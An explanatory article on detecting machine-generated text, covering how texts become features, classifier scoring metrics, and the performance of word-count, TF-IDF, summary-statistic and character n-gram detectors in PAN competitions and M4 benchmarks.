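# Detecting machine-generated text with word counts, character n-grams and word embeddings: which representations work

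## How a text becomes numbers and how a detector is scored

Detecting machine-generated text means deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from what came before. People want detectors mostly because language models can be misused. *Machine Generated Text* (Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, 2022) lists phishing, disinformation, fake product reviews, academic dishonesty and spam as misuses.

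Many detectors learn from texts whose origin is known. A developer turns each text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and trains an algorithm, called a classifier, to predict from those numbers whether a human or a machine wrote the text. A representation may hold word counts, counts of short runs of characters, or vectors from a neural network. No classifier can recover what the representation leaves out, so it makes sense to study the choice of representation separately from the choice of classifier. Other detectors need no labelled examples. Zero-shot detectors measure how much probability a language model assigns to the words of a text, and watermark detectors look for a signal that the model's developer deliberately hid in the text.

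### One text, two labels

PAN, a workshop series on text forensics and stylometry (the measurement of writing style), runs a yearly competition in detecting machine-generated text. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) describes the task in its usual form, in which a detector receives one text at a time and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 means human, above 0.5 means machine, and exactly 0.5 means no decision.

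Labelling every text as either human or machine-generated is a simplification, because some texts are a mixture. Crothers and colleagues count as machine-generated any natural-language text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which would include a student's own essay after a chatbot has polished it. Most corpora leave out mixed texts and contain only untouched human texts and wholly generated ones. PAN's 2025 competition had a separate subtask for mixed texts, with six categories that included human text polished by a machine and machine text edited by a human. A good score on a two-label corpus doesn't show how well a detector handles mixed texts.

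Accuracy at picking the human text out of a pair is not comparable with accuracy on single texts. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann et al., 2024) describes PAN's 2024 competition, in which entrants received two texts, knew that exactly one was human, and had to identify it. The organisers ranked seven versions of the problem by difficulty, with this one the easiest and classifying a single text the hardest. Knowing that exactly one text is human helps because the detector only has to compare the two scores. If it scores the human text 0.8 and the machine text 0.9 for being machine-written, it gets the pair right, although it would label both as machine-written if it saw them separately.

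The other related task is identifying which model generated a text. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020) already distinguished this task from human-or-machine detection in the GPT-2 era. A system that identifies generators chooses from a fixed list, so it must mislabel any text from a model outside the list, though a human-or-machine detector can still classify that text correctly.

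### From corpus to label

The steps are easiest to follow with one sentence: "The bus was late because the road was icy." Suppose a language model wrote it.

A developer first needs a corpus of texts reliably labelled as human or machine. PAN uses human texts written before chatbots existed, such as nineteenth-century novels and American news articles from 2021. For the 2025 machine texts, Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, had GPT-4o summarise the human essays and novel passages, then had 14 models write new texts from the summaries. This keeps the human and machine texts on similar subjects. If the human texts were about buses and the machine texts about law, a classifier could score well by learning the subject.

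The texts must next be cleaned, because the model may have written "Sure! Here is a sentence about winter:" before the sentence itself, and a classifier that learns to spot "Sure!" learns very little about machine-generated text in general. When Wang, Mansurov and colleagues built the corpus in *M4* (2023), they worried about similar giveaways, such as bullet points and runs of blank lines. They also set a minimum length of 1,000 characters for English, because OpenAI's own detector came with a warning that shorter texts were difficult. In *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2025) found that many M4 texts still contained the prompt, which made up half of the text from one generator, BLOOMz. They also found machine texts in RAID, another large benchmark, that were one character long, too short for any representation to help.

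For a word-count representation, the developer lowercases the sentence, splits it into nine words and counts how often each word in a fixed vocabulary appears. With a toy vocabulary of *because, bus, however, late, the, was*, the sentence becomes the list (1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 2). "Road" and "icy" are not counted because they aren't in the vocabulary. The list also loses word order, so "The road was late because the bus was icy" gives the same counts, as it would with any vocabulary. Counting three-character runs, or averaging one vector per word, would give quite different numbers for the same sentence.

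The classifier then computes a score. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, then adds the products and a constant to get a total *z*. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) converts *z* to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 1.1, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.5, and the constant is 0.2. Then *z* = 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 1.0 + 0.2 = −0.3, and the score is about 0.43.

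The detector needs a threshold to turn the bus sentence's score of 0.43 into a label. With a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly labels this machine-written sentence "human". Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would correct that label but also mislabel more human texts as machine-written. Developers should set the threshold on validation data, a part of the corpus that they keep out of both training and the final test. Finally, they compare the detector's labels with the true labels over the whole test set, where the bus sentence counts as one missed machine text at the 0.5 threshold.

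### The classifiers that recur

Three common classifiers come down to a weighted sum like the one above and differ in how they find the weights.

- Multinomial naive Bayes estimates how often each vocabulary word occurs in the human and in the machine training texts. It then multiplies these probabilities over the words of a new text, as if words occurred independently of one another, and picks the class with the larger product after allowing for how common each class is. It expects counts or other non-negative numbers, so it does not fit word vectors, which contain negative values.
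- Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the true labels of the training texts as probable as possible. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, which matters when there are more features than texts.
- A linear support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, with a penalty for training texts that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. Its raw output is a signed distance from the boundary, and a further calibration step has to convert that into a probability.

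The other two build on decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests on single features, such as whether "however" occurs more than twice.

- A random forest grows many trees, each on a random sample of the training texts and with a random choice of features at each test, and averages their votes. Single trees tend to memorise their training data, and averaging evens out much of that.
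- Gradient-boosted trees grow one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors that the earlier ones left. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular implementations.

Developers combine representations and classifiers in different ways. In 2024, Lorenz and colleagues, a PAN team, used naive Bayes, logistic regression and a linear SVM on the same 1,000 weighted word counts. In 2025, Sun and colleagues had five classifiers vote, including a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees. When two papers differ in both representation and classifier, readers can't tell from the scores alone which one caused the gap between them.

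### Scores from one table

Nearly every score in the detection literature comes from a table of four counts, the confusion matrix. PAN's task page prints a specimen to show the format of its output:

| | Labelled human | Labelled machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written (1,277) | 1,211 true negatives (TN) | 66 false positives (FP) |
| Machine-written (2,312) | 27 false negatives (FN) | 2,285 true positives (TP) |

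"Positive" means machine here, as in most detection papers. The standard scores follow:

| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all texts | 0.974 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.972 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.988 |
| F1 (machine class) | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.980 |
| F1 (human class) | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0.963 |
| Macro F1 | mean of the two F1 values | 0.972 |
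| Matthews correlation | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | 0.943 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.052 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly. Precision is the share of texts labelled "machine" that are machine-generated, and recall is the share of machine-generated texts that the detector identifies. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two when they differ. F1 ignores true negatives, so macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, giving each equal weight. Matthews correlation uses all four counts (true and false positives and negatives) and ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 equivalent to guessing. The choice of measure matters most when one class outnumbers the other. Here, labelling every text "machine" would give an accuracy of 0.644.

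The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector labels as machine-written. For a teacher, it may matter more than anything else in the table, because each false positive could lead to a false accusation. In the specimen, the rate is about one human text in nineteen, even though the accuracy is 0.974.

ROC-AUC, another common score, requires more than the four counts at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 produces a new confusion matrix at each step, and plotting recall against the false positive rate at every step draws the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting half. If two machine texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two human texts score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible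 pairs are in the right order and ROC-AUC is 0.75. Like the task of picking the machine text out of a random pair, ROC-AUC measures only how well a detector orders texts. A detector can order them perfectly and still mislabel many at the threshold its users have. Bevendorff and colleagues object in *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection* that a lone ROC-AUC figure, with no fixed threshold, can turn into "wishful thinking". They would prefer that developers calibrate the threshold to the intended use and let detectors abstain, since declining hard cases can lower the false positive rate without reducing accuracy on the rest.

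PAN's scoring allows detectors to abstain. C@1 is a version of accuracy that credits each non-answer with the average accuracy of the remaining cases. The specimen's C@1 is 0.984 and its plain accuracy is 0.974, presumably because some of its texts received a score of exactly 0.5, which counts as a non-answer. F0.5u weights precision above recall and counts non-answers as missed machine texts. PAN's version of the Brier score is one minus the average squared distance between score and true label, so confident mistakes lower it most. PAN averages these three measures with F1 and ROC-AUC to rank entrants. In 2025 it computed each measure on every subset of the test data and then averaged the results, so a subset with only 22 human texts counted as much as one with 957. A small difference in such an average may be noise, and a significance test is needed to tell.

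### The corpora, and what "unseen" means

A few corpora supply much of the evidence. HC3, as Wang and colleagues describe it, pairs answers from human experts with answers from ChatGPT to nearly 40,000 questions in English and Chinese. M4 holds about 148,000 texts in seven languages. Its sources include Wikipedia and peer reviews, and its six generators include GPT-4 and BLOOMz. DAIGT V2 is a set of student and machine essays from the data-science site Kaggle. Its apparent forerunner, *daigt proper train dataset* (thedrcat, 2023), combines essays by American school students with output from ChatGPT, Llama, Falcon, Mistral and Claude. The PAN data began with news in 2024 and added essays and fiction in 2025.

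Developers can test a detector on any of them in two different ways. In a random split, the developer shuffles one corpus, trains on most of it and tests on the rest. The detector hasn't seen the test texts, but it has trained on texts with the same topics, genres and generators. The student essays in the Kaggle set, for example, come from the PERSUADE corpus, whose roughly 25,000 essays answer only 15 prompts, according to *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation*. A random split therefore puts essays on the same prompt in both the training and test data. The Kaggle set also comes divided into ten random parts with the sources balanced across them, so each test part resembles its training data about as closely as possible.

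In a shifted test, the test texts deliberately differ from the training texts in topic, genre, generator or editing. Wang and colleagues keep the generator fixed while they train on one source, such as Wikipedia, and test on the others. They then keep the source fixed and vary the generator. Changing one thing at a time shows which change lowers the detector's score. In 2025, PAN's organisers included texts by OpenAI's o1 model only in the test data. They also instructed models to disguise their style, for example by writing like a seven-year-old or starting every sentence with an alliteration.

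A feature that is useful in one domain can be absent from another. David Condrey's team reports in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) that features keyed to particular generators strongly separated the classes in the training data of another PAN task, which used reasoning traces, but never occurred in texts from outside that domain. For a classifier that relies on such a feature, its value is zero in every new text, and a random split would not reveal this.

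Bevendorff and colleagues think that no choice of split can fix the underlying problem. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to separate one human author, A, from a language model, and then gives it a text by another person, B. The classifier has only two labels, and nothing in its training ensures that it will give B's text the same label as A's. Adding B to the corpus leaves the same problem with the next author, and no corpus will ever hold a representative sample of everyone who writes. They conclude that detection is a one-class problem, in which the detector must decide whether a text is similar enough to a model's known output. Their argument depends partly on a forecast that models will write more and more like individual people. They concede that models might instead settle into a recognisable average style, in which case the two-class approach could keep working for longer than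 they expect.

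## Word counts, TF-IDF and simple text statistics

Word-count detectors apply the last section's method to thousands of words instead of six, and they usually reweight the counts before passing them to a classifier. The method is old and runs on any laptop, but a word-count detector finished third of 30 entrants in PAN's 2024 competition, ahead of most of the neural networks.

### From counts to TF-IDF

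With a vocabulary of *V* words, normally the words of the training texts, a bag of words represents a text *d* as the list

x(*d*) = (tf(1, *d*), tf(2, *d*), …, tf(*V*, *d*))

where tf(*t*, *d*), the term frequency, is the number of times word *t* occurs in *d*. Most entries are zero, because the vocabulary may hold tens of thousands of words and an article uses a few hundred. Some developers add two-word phrases to the vocabulary, which preserves a little word order but makes the list much longer.

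The largest raw counts belong to words such as "the", which occur in nearly every text. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) shrinks them. Very frequent words carry less information than words found in a small fraction of the texts, according to scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, a documentation page of the Python library that many detection papers use. If df(*t*) of the *n* texts in a corpus contain the word *t*, the plain version of the inverse document frequency is

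idf(*t*) = ln(*n* / df(*t*))

A word that occurs in every text then gets ln 1 = 0 and vanishes from the representation, however often it occurs. The smoothed version, which is scikit-learn's default, avoids this:

idf(*t*) = ln[(1 + *n*) / (1 + df(*t*))] + 1

The ones inside the logarithm prevent division by zero. They have the same effect as adding a text that contains every word exactly once, according to the library's documentation, reproduced in OCaml's *package sklearn*. The final 1 keeps words that appear in every text, as "the" often does, from getting a weight of zero.

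Two other adjustments are common. Sublinear term frequency, as defined in FreeDiscovery's *Feature extraction*, replaces tf with 1 + ln(tf), so ten occurrences of a word count about 3.3 times as much as one. Length normalisation divides every entry by the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so that long articles don't get larger numbers just because they are long. If term frequency is linear, a text pasted twice in a row then has exactly the same representation as the original. By default, scikit-learn normalises length and leaves term frequency linear.

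Take three short texts:

1. The mayor told the reporter.
2. The mayor emphasized the challenges.
3. The reporter told the truth.

| Word | Count in text 1 | Count in text 2 | Count in text 3 | Texts with the word | Smoothed IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.000 |
| mayor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.288 |
| told | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.288 |
| reporter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.288 |
| emphasized | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.693 |
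| challenges | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.693 |
| truth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.693 |

In text 2, "the" gets 2 × 1.000 = 2, "mayor" gets 1.288, and "emphasized" and "challenges" get 1.693 each. Dividing each value by 3.375, the square root of the sum of their squares, gives the TF-IDF column below. The same steps with raw counts and with sublinear term frequency give the other two columns.

| Word in text 2 | Counts, normalised | TF-IDF, normalised | Sublinear TF-IDF, normalised |
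|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.756 | 0.593 | 0.529 |
| mayor | 0.378 | 0.382 | 0.402 |
| emphasized | 0.378 | 0.502 | 0.529 |
| challenges | 0.378 | 0.502 | 0.529 |

With raw counts, the value for "the" is twice the value for "emphasized". TF-IDF reduces the ratio to about 1.2, and adding sublinear term frequency makes the two values equal. IDF varies much more in real corpora. In a corpus of 10,000 texts, a word that occurs in ten of them has a smoothed IDF of about 7.8, while a word that occurs in all of them has an IDF of 1.

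### One weight per word

A linear classifier is one that computes the weighted sum from the last section, here with one weight *w*(*t*) for each word in the vocabulary:

*z* = *b* + Σ *w*(*t*) · *x*(*t*)

where *b* is the constant. A positive weight moves the text towards "machine" and a negative weight moves it towards "human". Suppose training produced weights of 2.0 for "emphasized", 1.4 for "challenges", 0.1 for "the" and −0.2 for "mayor", with a constant of −0.8. Using the TF-IDF column, text 2 gets 1.00 + 0.70 + 0.06 − 0.08 − 0.80 = 0.88, which logistic regression converts to a score of 0.71. Anyone who asks why the detector suspects text 2 can read the answer off the sum: mostly "emphasized", then "challenges". It is much harder to get an explanation like this from a neural network.

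Naive Bayes also comes down to one weight per word, but it calculates the weight directly from frequencies:

*w*(*t*) = ln P(*t* | machine) − ln P(*t* | human)

A weight of 1 means the word is about 2.7 times as frequent in machine text as in human text, and a weight of 2 means about 7.4 times.

The weights that logistic regression and SVMs learn are harder to interpret, because each weight depends on which other words are in the vocabulary. If "challenges" appeared only alongside "emphasized", the classifier could put the weight on either word or split it between them.

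IDF gives a linear classifier no new information. It multiplies all the entries for a word by the same constant, which the classifier could cancel by dividing the word's weight by that constant. IDF matters mainly because developers penalise large weights. A rare word with a large IDF needs a smaller weight to have the same effect, so the penalty reduces its influence less. Counts and TF-IDF should therefore give similar accuracy with logistic regression and linear SVMs.

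### Why word frequencies give models away

A language model that predicted human text perfectly and sampled words from its predictions would use each word as often as people do. Word counts can therefore detect machine-generated text only if its word frequencies differ from those of human text. For GPT-2, released in 2019, the clearest cause of such differences was the rule for choosing words from the model's predictions.

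At each step, GPT-2 assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The simplest rule draws a token at random using these probabilities. Top-*k* sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.96. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito et al., 2019) compared the three. Top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40 cut out so many rare words that the 500 most common tokens made up about 80% of the first tokens in its texts. In human texts and texts from the other two rules, it took at least 1,100 tokens to reach the same share.

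For each rule they trained a logistic regression on token counts, with up to 250,000 machine texts and as many web texts, all cut to 192 tokens. They compared it with BERT, a pretrained transformer that they fine-tuned on the same data, and with university students who had practised on ten examples. These are the accuracies, where guessing would give 0.50:

| Rule for picking words | Token counts | Fine-tuned BERT | Students |
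|---|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* (*k* = 40) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Nucleus (0.96) | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| No restriction | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Word counts worked well only on top-*k* text, which the students found hardest to detect. Top-*k* sampling removes unlikely words, so the text read smoothly to people but had the wrong word frequencies. The other two results fairly measure how little signal the counts carried otherwise. Ippolito and colleagues took their human texts from the same kind of web pages that GPT-2 had trained on, so the classifier could gain little from learning the genre.

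OpenAI's 2019 tests fit this account. Jawahar and colleagues report that Solaiman and colleagues used logistic regression on TF-IDF values of single words and word pairs to detect GPT-2 text. Larger versions of GPT-2 were harder to detect than smaller ones, and text generated with top-*k* sampling was easier to detect than text generated with nucleus sampling. Further training on Amazon reviews also made GPT-2 harder to detect, presumably because its vocabulary moved closer to that of human reviewers.

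If frequencies are the main signal, ignoring word order should reduce accuracy only slightly. Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) tested this on a related problem in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*. They generated news articles with Grover, another model from the GPT-2 era, under different settings, and trained classifiers to identify the setting from the text. Averaged over ten such tasks, a linear classifier that ignored word order reached 47.9% accuracy, and a small transformer that used it reached 48.7%. Chance was 29.3%. When the task was to identify the model's size, the linear classifier did slightly better than the transformer, with 43.7% against 42.2%.

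Tay and colleagues' result shows that word order alone adds little when a small network has to learn everything from the detection data. It doesn't show that a pretrained network adds little, because they trained their transformer from scratch, whereas the BERT model that beat token counts by 9 to 21 points had already learned from a large amount of text. Their order-free classifier averaged word vectors that it learned during training, so it was not a pure count model. Several of the tasks also involved settings of top-*k* or nucleus sampling, which change word frequencies directly.

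Unlike GPT-2, chatbots get further training to give helpful, polished answers, and this changes their vocabulary too. In M4, Wang and colleagues counted 252,244 distinct words in the English human texts and 95,775 in the ChatGPT texts. The average human text had 228 distinct words and the average ChatGPT text had 170. Some of this gap is probably due to length, since longer texts contain more distinct words. In peer reviews, the ChatGPT average was slightly higher than the human one, at 151 to 142. Within one kind of source, only 20% to 35% of distinct words occurred in both the human and the machine texts. This leaves plenty of words that a classifier could use to tell them apart, though many of these will be names and other rare words that never recur.

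### A student project against the neural detectors

The best evidence for word counts on chatbot text comes from *BaselineAvengers at PAN 2024* (Lorenz, Aygüler and colleagues, 2024), which began as a programming assignment in an introductory course at Bauhaus-Universität Weimar. The team entered that year's PAN competition, where detectors had to pick the human text out of a pair. The training data were American news articles from 2021 and machine versions by models such as GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The team scored each text separately, then averaged the probability that the first was human and the probability that the second was not.

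They first tried three classifiers with two representations on a validation split of 100 samples from the training data:

| Classifier | TF-IDF | Raw counts |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial naive Bayes | 0.770 | 0.874 |
| Logistic regression | 0.927 | 0.922 |
| Linear SVM | 0.932 | 0.925 |

As expected, logistic regression and the SVM performed almost the same with counts as with TF-IDF. The gaps of 0.005 and 0.007 are too small to be meaningful on a split of this size. Naive Bayes scored ten points lower with TF-IDF, for reasons explained in the section on failing combinations.

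The absolute scores need more caution. An accuracy of 0.927 is impossible on exactly 100 texts, so each sample presumably contains several texts, perhaps a human article and its machine versions. Lorenz and colleagues do not report the proportion of human to machine texts. If every human article came with 13 machine versions, as in the training data, a detector that always answered "machine" would score 0.929.

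The competition's test set avoids this problem because each pair contains one human text and one machine text. The table compares the three entries with Binoculars, the best of the organisers' baselines. Binoculars is a zero-shot detector that measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. The last column gives the lowest mean score over ten disguised versions of the test set.

| Detector | ROC-AUC | Brier | C@1 | F1 | F0.5u | Mean | Worst of ten |
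|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.998 | 0.859 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.956 | 0.884 |
| Logistic regression | 0.996 | 0.884 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.958 | 0.837 |
| Linear SVM | 0.994 | 0.923 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.969 | 0.832 |
| Binoculars | 0.972 | 0.957 | 0.966 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.342 |
| Median entrant | 0.911 | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.869 | 0.867 | 0.889 | 0.605 |

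The SVM's mean score is only 0.004 higher than that of Binoculars. The paper's text says the SVM beats every baseline on all measures, but its table shows the SVM behind Binoculars on the Brier score. All three word-count detectors did badly on that measure, mostly because they gave correct answers scores too close to 0.5. Naive Bayes chose wrongly in about 2.5% of pairs, and even completely confident mistakes could account for only 0.025 of the 0.141 it lost. The rest must come from its correct answers. All three detectors were slightly better than Binoculars at choosing the right text.

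The gap is much larger on disguised text, where the SVM's worst score was 0.832 and Binoculars' was 0.342. Naive Bayes had the highest worst score of the four, 0.884, but the lowest mean on the ordinary test set. Word counts also beat Binoculars in the organisers' ranking, which covers 70 versions of the test data and penalises uneven performance. Bevendorff and colleagues put the team third in that ranking, with 0.886 to Binoculars' 0.741. On the undisguised test set alone, the team was ninth, with 0.946 to Binoculars' 0.928. The overall winner, which combined two fine-tuned large language models with Binoculars, scored 0.924 over the 70 versions.

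Some of this robustness comes from the pair format. In one disguise, the organisers had the models write in German, and the word-count detector, with its English vocabulary, scored almost perfectly. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that it had learned the features of human text more than those of machine text. Another, simpler reason is that only the machine text in each pair was German, so the detector found words typical of human writing in one text and hardly any words from its vocabulary in the other. A German text by a human would also have contained hardly any of those words, so a detector that had to label it alone would have had almost no evidence to use.

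Swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets works in a similar way. The organisers replaced 15% of the characters, so if each character is equally likely to change, a ten-letter word such as "emphasized" stays unchanged only about one time in five. The machine text loses most of its telltale words, but the comparison can still give the right answer as long as the human text in the pair is unaltered.

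The two papers give conflicting vocabulary sizes. Bevendorff and colleagues mention the top 1,000 terms, while Lorenz's team describes using every token in the training data. This could matter to anyone repeating the result, because a vocabulary of 1,000 common words leaves out most names and topic words.

### Human words or news words?

Because each word has a weight, Lorenz and colleagues could list the 25 words that most strongly indicated each class in their naive Bayes model. The scale of their chart ends near 2, so even the strongest indicators were only several times as frequent in one class as in the other. The detector gets its accuracy by combining weak evidence from many words.

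The machine list includes "article", "importance", "conclusion", "underscores", "testament", "resilience" and "amidst". Six of its 25 entries are forms of "emphasize" or "highlight". The logistic regression and SVM lists each have 20 machine words and share 15 of them, and "significant" has the largest weight in both. The team attributes this vocabulary to the academic and professional writing in the models' training data, but did not test that explanation.

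The human list can be sorted into four groups:

| Group | Words |
|---|---|
| Days of the week | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, Sunday |
| Other references to time | morning, afternoon, earlier, ago, Sept |
| Reporting what someone said | told, said, says, say, asked, wrote |
| Informal English | really, got, bit, things, didn, doesn, wasn, won |

("Didn", "doesn" and "wasn" are what remains of contractions after the software splits them at the apostrophe. "Won" may come from "won't" or from sports reports.)

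On this sorting, 17 of the 25 human words are routine news vocabulary for reporting who said what and on which day. They separate human from machine text within this corpus, where the machine texts are also news articles. But a human-written essay on photosynthesis would rarely contain "Wednesday" or "told", leaving only the machine list as evidence, and students freely use words on that list such as "conclusion", "importance" and "significant". A detector trained on this corpus would probably misclassify many students' own essays as machine-generated.

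Weekdays may not be a sign of human news writing in general. As in the 2025 competition, the models worked from summaries, in this case ten key points that GPT-4 Turbo drew from each human article. Such a summary can easily omit the day an event happened. If the summaries did omit the weekdays, the models left them out because they never received them, and a user who pasted full notes into a chatbot would get an article that includes them.

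Some of the words that mark text as machine-generated also look like traces of the procedure used to produce it. The organisers asked the models to write an "article", and although they deleted phrases such as "Here's your article:" by hand, "article" still tops the machine list for naive Bayes. "Incident" ranks high on the lists for the other two classifiers, which probably reflects the content of the news more than how language models write.

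The contrast in reporting verbs is more convincing. Human reporters wrote "said" and "told" where the models wrote "stated", "emphasized" and "expressed". Both had quotations to introduce, so this is a real difference in style, though it only appears in texts that quote people. The eight informal words seem most likely to carry over to other genres, but they would fail on careful academic prose, where people also avoid "didn't".

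All these lists describe models from 2023 and early 2024, and newer models may favour other words. Recent benchmarks give little evidence on this. *DetectRL-X* (2026) compares twelve detectors, none of which uses word counts, but PAN used a TF-IDF classifier as a baseline for its 2025 competition (see the section on new topics and generators).

### Replacing the words with a few statistics

A detector can also drop the vocabulary and describe a text with a few summary statistics instead of thousands of numbers. The bus sentence from the last section, "The bus was late because the road was icy", has nine words with an average length of 3.7 letters. Seven of the words are distinct, so its type-token ratio (distinct words divided by all words) is 7/9, or 0.78. With the full stop, it has one punctuation mark in 42 characters.

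For M4, Wang and colleagues trained an SVM on statistics of this sort. The features included the numbers of characters, letters and special characters, the numbers of punctuation marks and function words (such as "the" and "of"), the number of sentences, and the average lengths of words and sentences. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024), in *M4GT-Bench*, used the same features on an extended corpus that added student essays. Their table of human-or-machine results names the classifier as logistic regression, although the text describes an SVM. Both papers also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, on the same data. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

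| Test | Stylistic statistics | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| M4, ChatGPT: same source in training and test | 92.3 to 100 | 89.7 to 100 |
| M4, ChatGPT: different source in test | 46.6 to 96.8 | 18.3 to 99.5 |
| M4GT-Bench: all generators in training | 84.9 | 99.3 |
| M4GT-Bench: test generator missing from training | 56.7 to 71.9 | 60.3 to 83.0 |
| M4GT-Bench: human or which of six generators | 35.3 | 97.0 |

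With one generator and one source, simple text statistics reached 100% on ChatGPT's abstracts of scientific papers, but a perfect score from such simple features is a reason to check the corpus. At least one of the prompts for those abstracts asked for 150 to 220 words, and the total number of words is one of the features. When the team extended the corpus, it removed line breaks that PDF conversion had left in the newly added human abstracts. If the original human abstracts had the same line breaks, a count of special characters may have picked them up.

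Accuracy fell to 84.9% when all sources and generators were mixed together. A likely reason is that typical sentence length and punctuation differ between sources. A 30-word sentence, for example, is normal in a scientific abstract but odd in cooking instructions. The statistics were even less accurate at identifying which generator wrote a text, scoring 35.3% compared with RoBERTa's 97.0%.

Simple text statistics contain no topic words, but this did not make them hold up better on new material. After training on how-to articles, the M4 detector had an accuracy of 46.6% on scientific abstracts, which is worse than guessing. RoBERTa was only slightly better when the source changed. Its accuracy on ChatGPT text averaged 73% over all 20 pairings of different sources, compared with 69% for the statistics. On GPT-4 text in M4GT-Bench, with GPT-4 missing from the training data, the statistics had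 a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 44.8%, so the detector seldom flagged human text but missed more than half of the machine texts.

Neither paper tested full word counts on these corpora, so no score directly measures what is lost by using only the simple statistics. However, anyone who has the raw count of every word can calculate the total number of words, the average word length and the type-token ratio, but can't recover the word counts from those statistics. For example, replacing "things" with "legacy", which also has six letters, doesn't change the average word length or the sentence length, and usually doesn't change the type-token ratio. Yet in Lorenz's naive Bayes classifier, "things" is one of the 25 words most indicative of human writing, and "legacy" is one of the 25 most indicative of machine-generated text.

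Simple text statistics don't require a vocabulary, so they work on texts full of unfamiliar words. A classifier with a few dozen features also needs fewer training texts than one with thousands. The statistics include punctuation and sentence boundaries, which a standard bag of words leaves out.

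## Character n-grams

A character n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive characters, counting spaces and punctuation marks. Character n-grams record both vocabulary and punctuation because the developer doesn't split the text into words.

### What the runs record

The phrase "It's icy." has nine characters, so a window three characters wide fits over it in seven positions. With an underscore for the space, its 3-grams are:

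It' | t's | 's_ | s_i | _ic | icy | cy.

The representation counts how often each 3-gram occurs in a text, and TF-IDF reweights these counts as it does for words. The standard word counter in scikit-learn would reduce the same phrase to "it" and "icy", dropping the apostrophe, the lone "s" and the full stop.

Many character n-grams match grammatical parts of words. The 4-gram "ing_" matches every word with that ending, and "n't" matches "didn't", "doesn't" and "wasn't". Lorenz's word counter cut these three at the apostrophe and treated them as unrelated words. The forms of "emphasize" that marked machine text in Lorenz's data all contain "emphas", so a classifier can learn one weight that applies to every form, including those that never occurred in training.

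Character n-grams capture the similarity between a misspelling and the correct word, whereas word counts treat "recieve" and "receive" as unrelated. With a space (_) on either side, each word has seven 3-grams, and they share three (_re, rec and ve_). The other four 3-grams in "recieve" also occur in correctly spelled words such as "special", "science", "believe" and "never", so identifying the error itself requires a longer n-gram, such as "eciev".

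N-grams of punctuation record habits such as putting a comma before or after a closing quotation mark. They can record spacing too, but not always with standard software. By default, scikit-learn's character counter lowercases the text and replaces any run of two or more spaces or line breaks with one space. Double spaces and blank lines are gone before counting starts, unless the developer overrides the default. (fastText also uses character n-grams, but only inside words and only to build word vectors, as the next section explains.)

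### Keeping the number of features down

An English keyboard can type 95 different characters, so there are 95ⁿ possible n-grams:

| *n* | Possible n-grams |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 2 | 9,025 |
| 3 | 857,375 |
| 4 | about 81 million |
| 5 | about 7.7 billion |

Most possible n-grams, such as "qzx;k", never occur in English text, but the number that do occur grows quickly with *n*. An article of 2,000 characters has about 350 words and 5,991 n-grams of lengths three to five.

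Very short n-grams carry too little information. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that letter statistics alone, with the letters shuffled, were not enough to identify which chatbot wrote a text. Very long n-grams are mostly names and phrases that never recur. Lengths of three to five characters are a common compromise, and the character baseline in *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of detection in mathematical writing, uses them.

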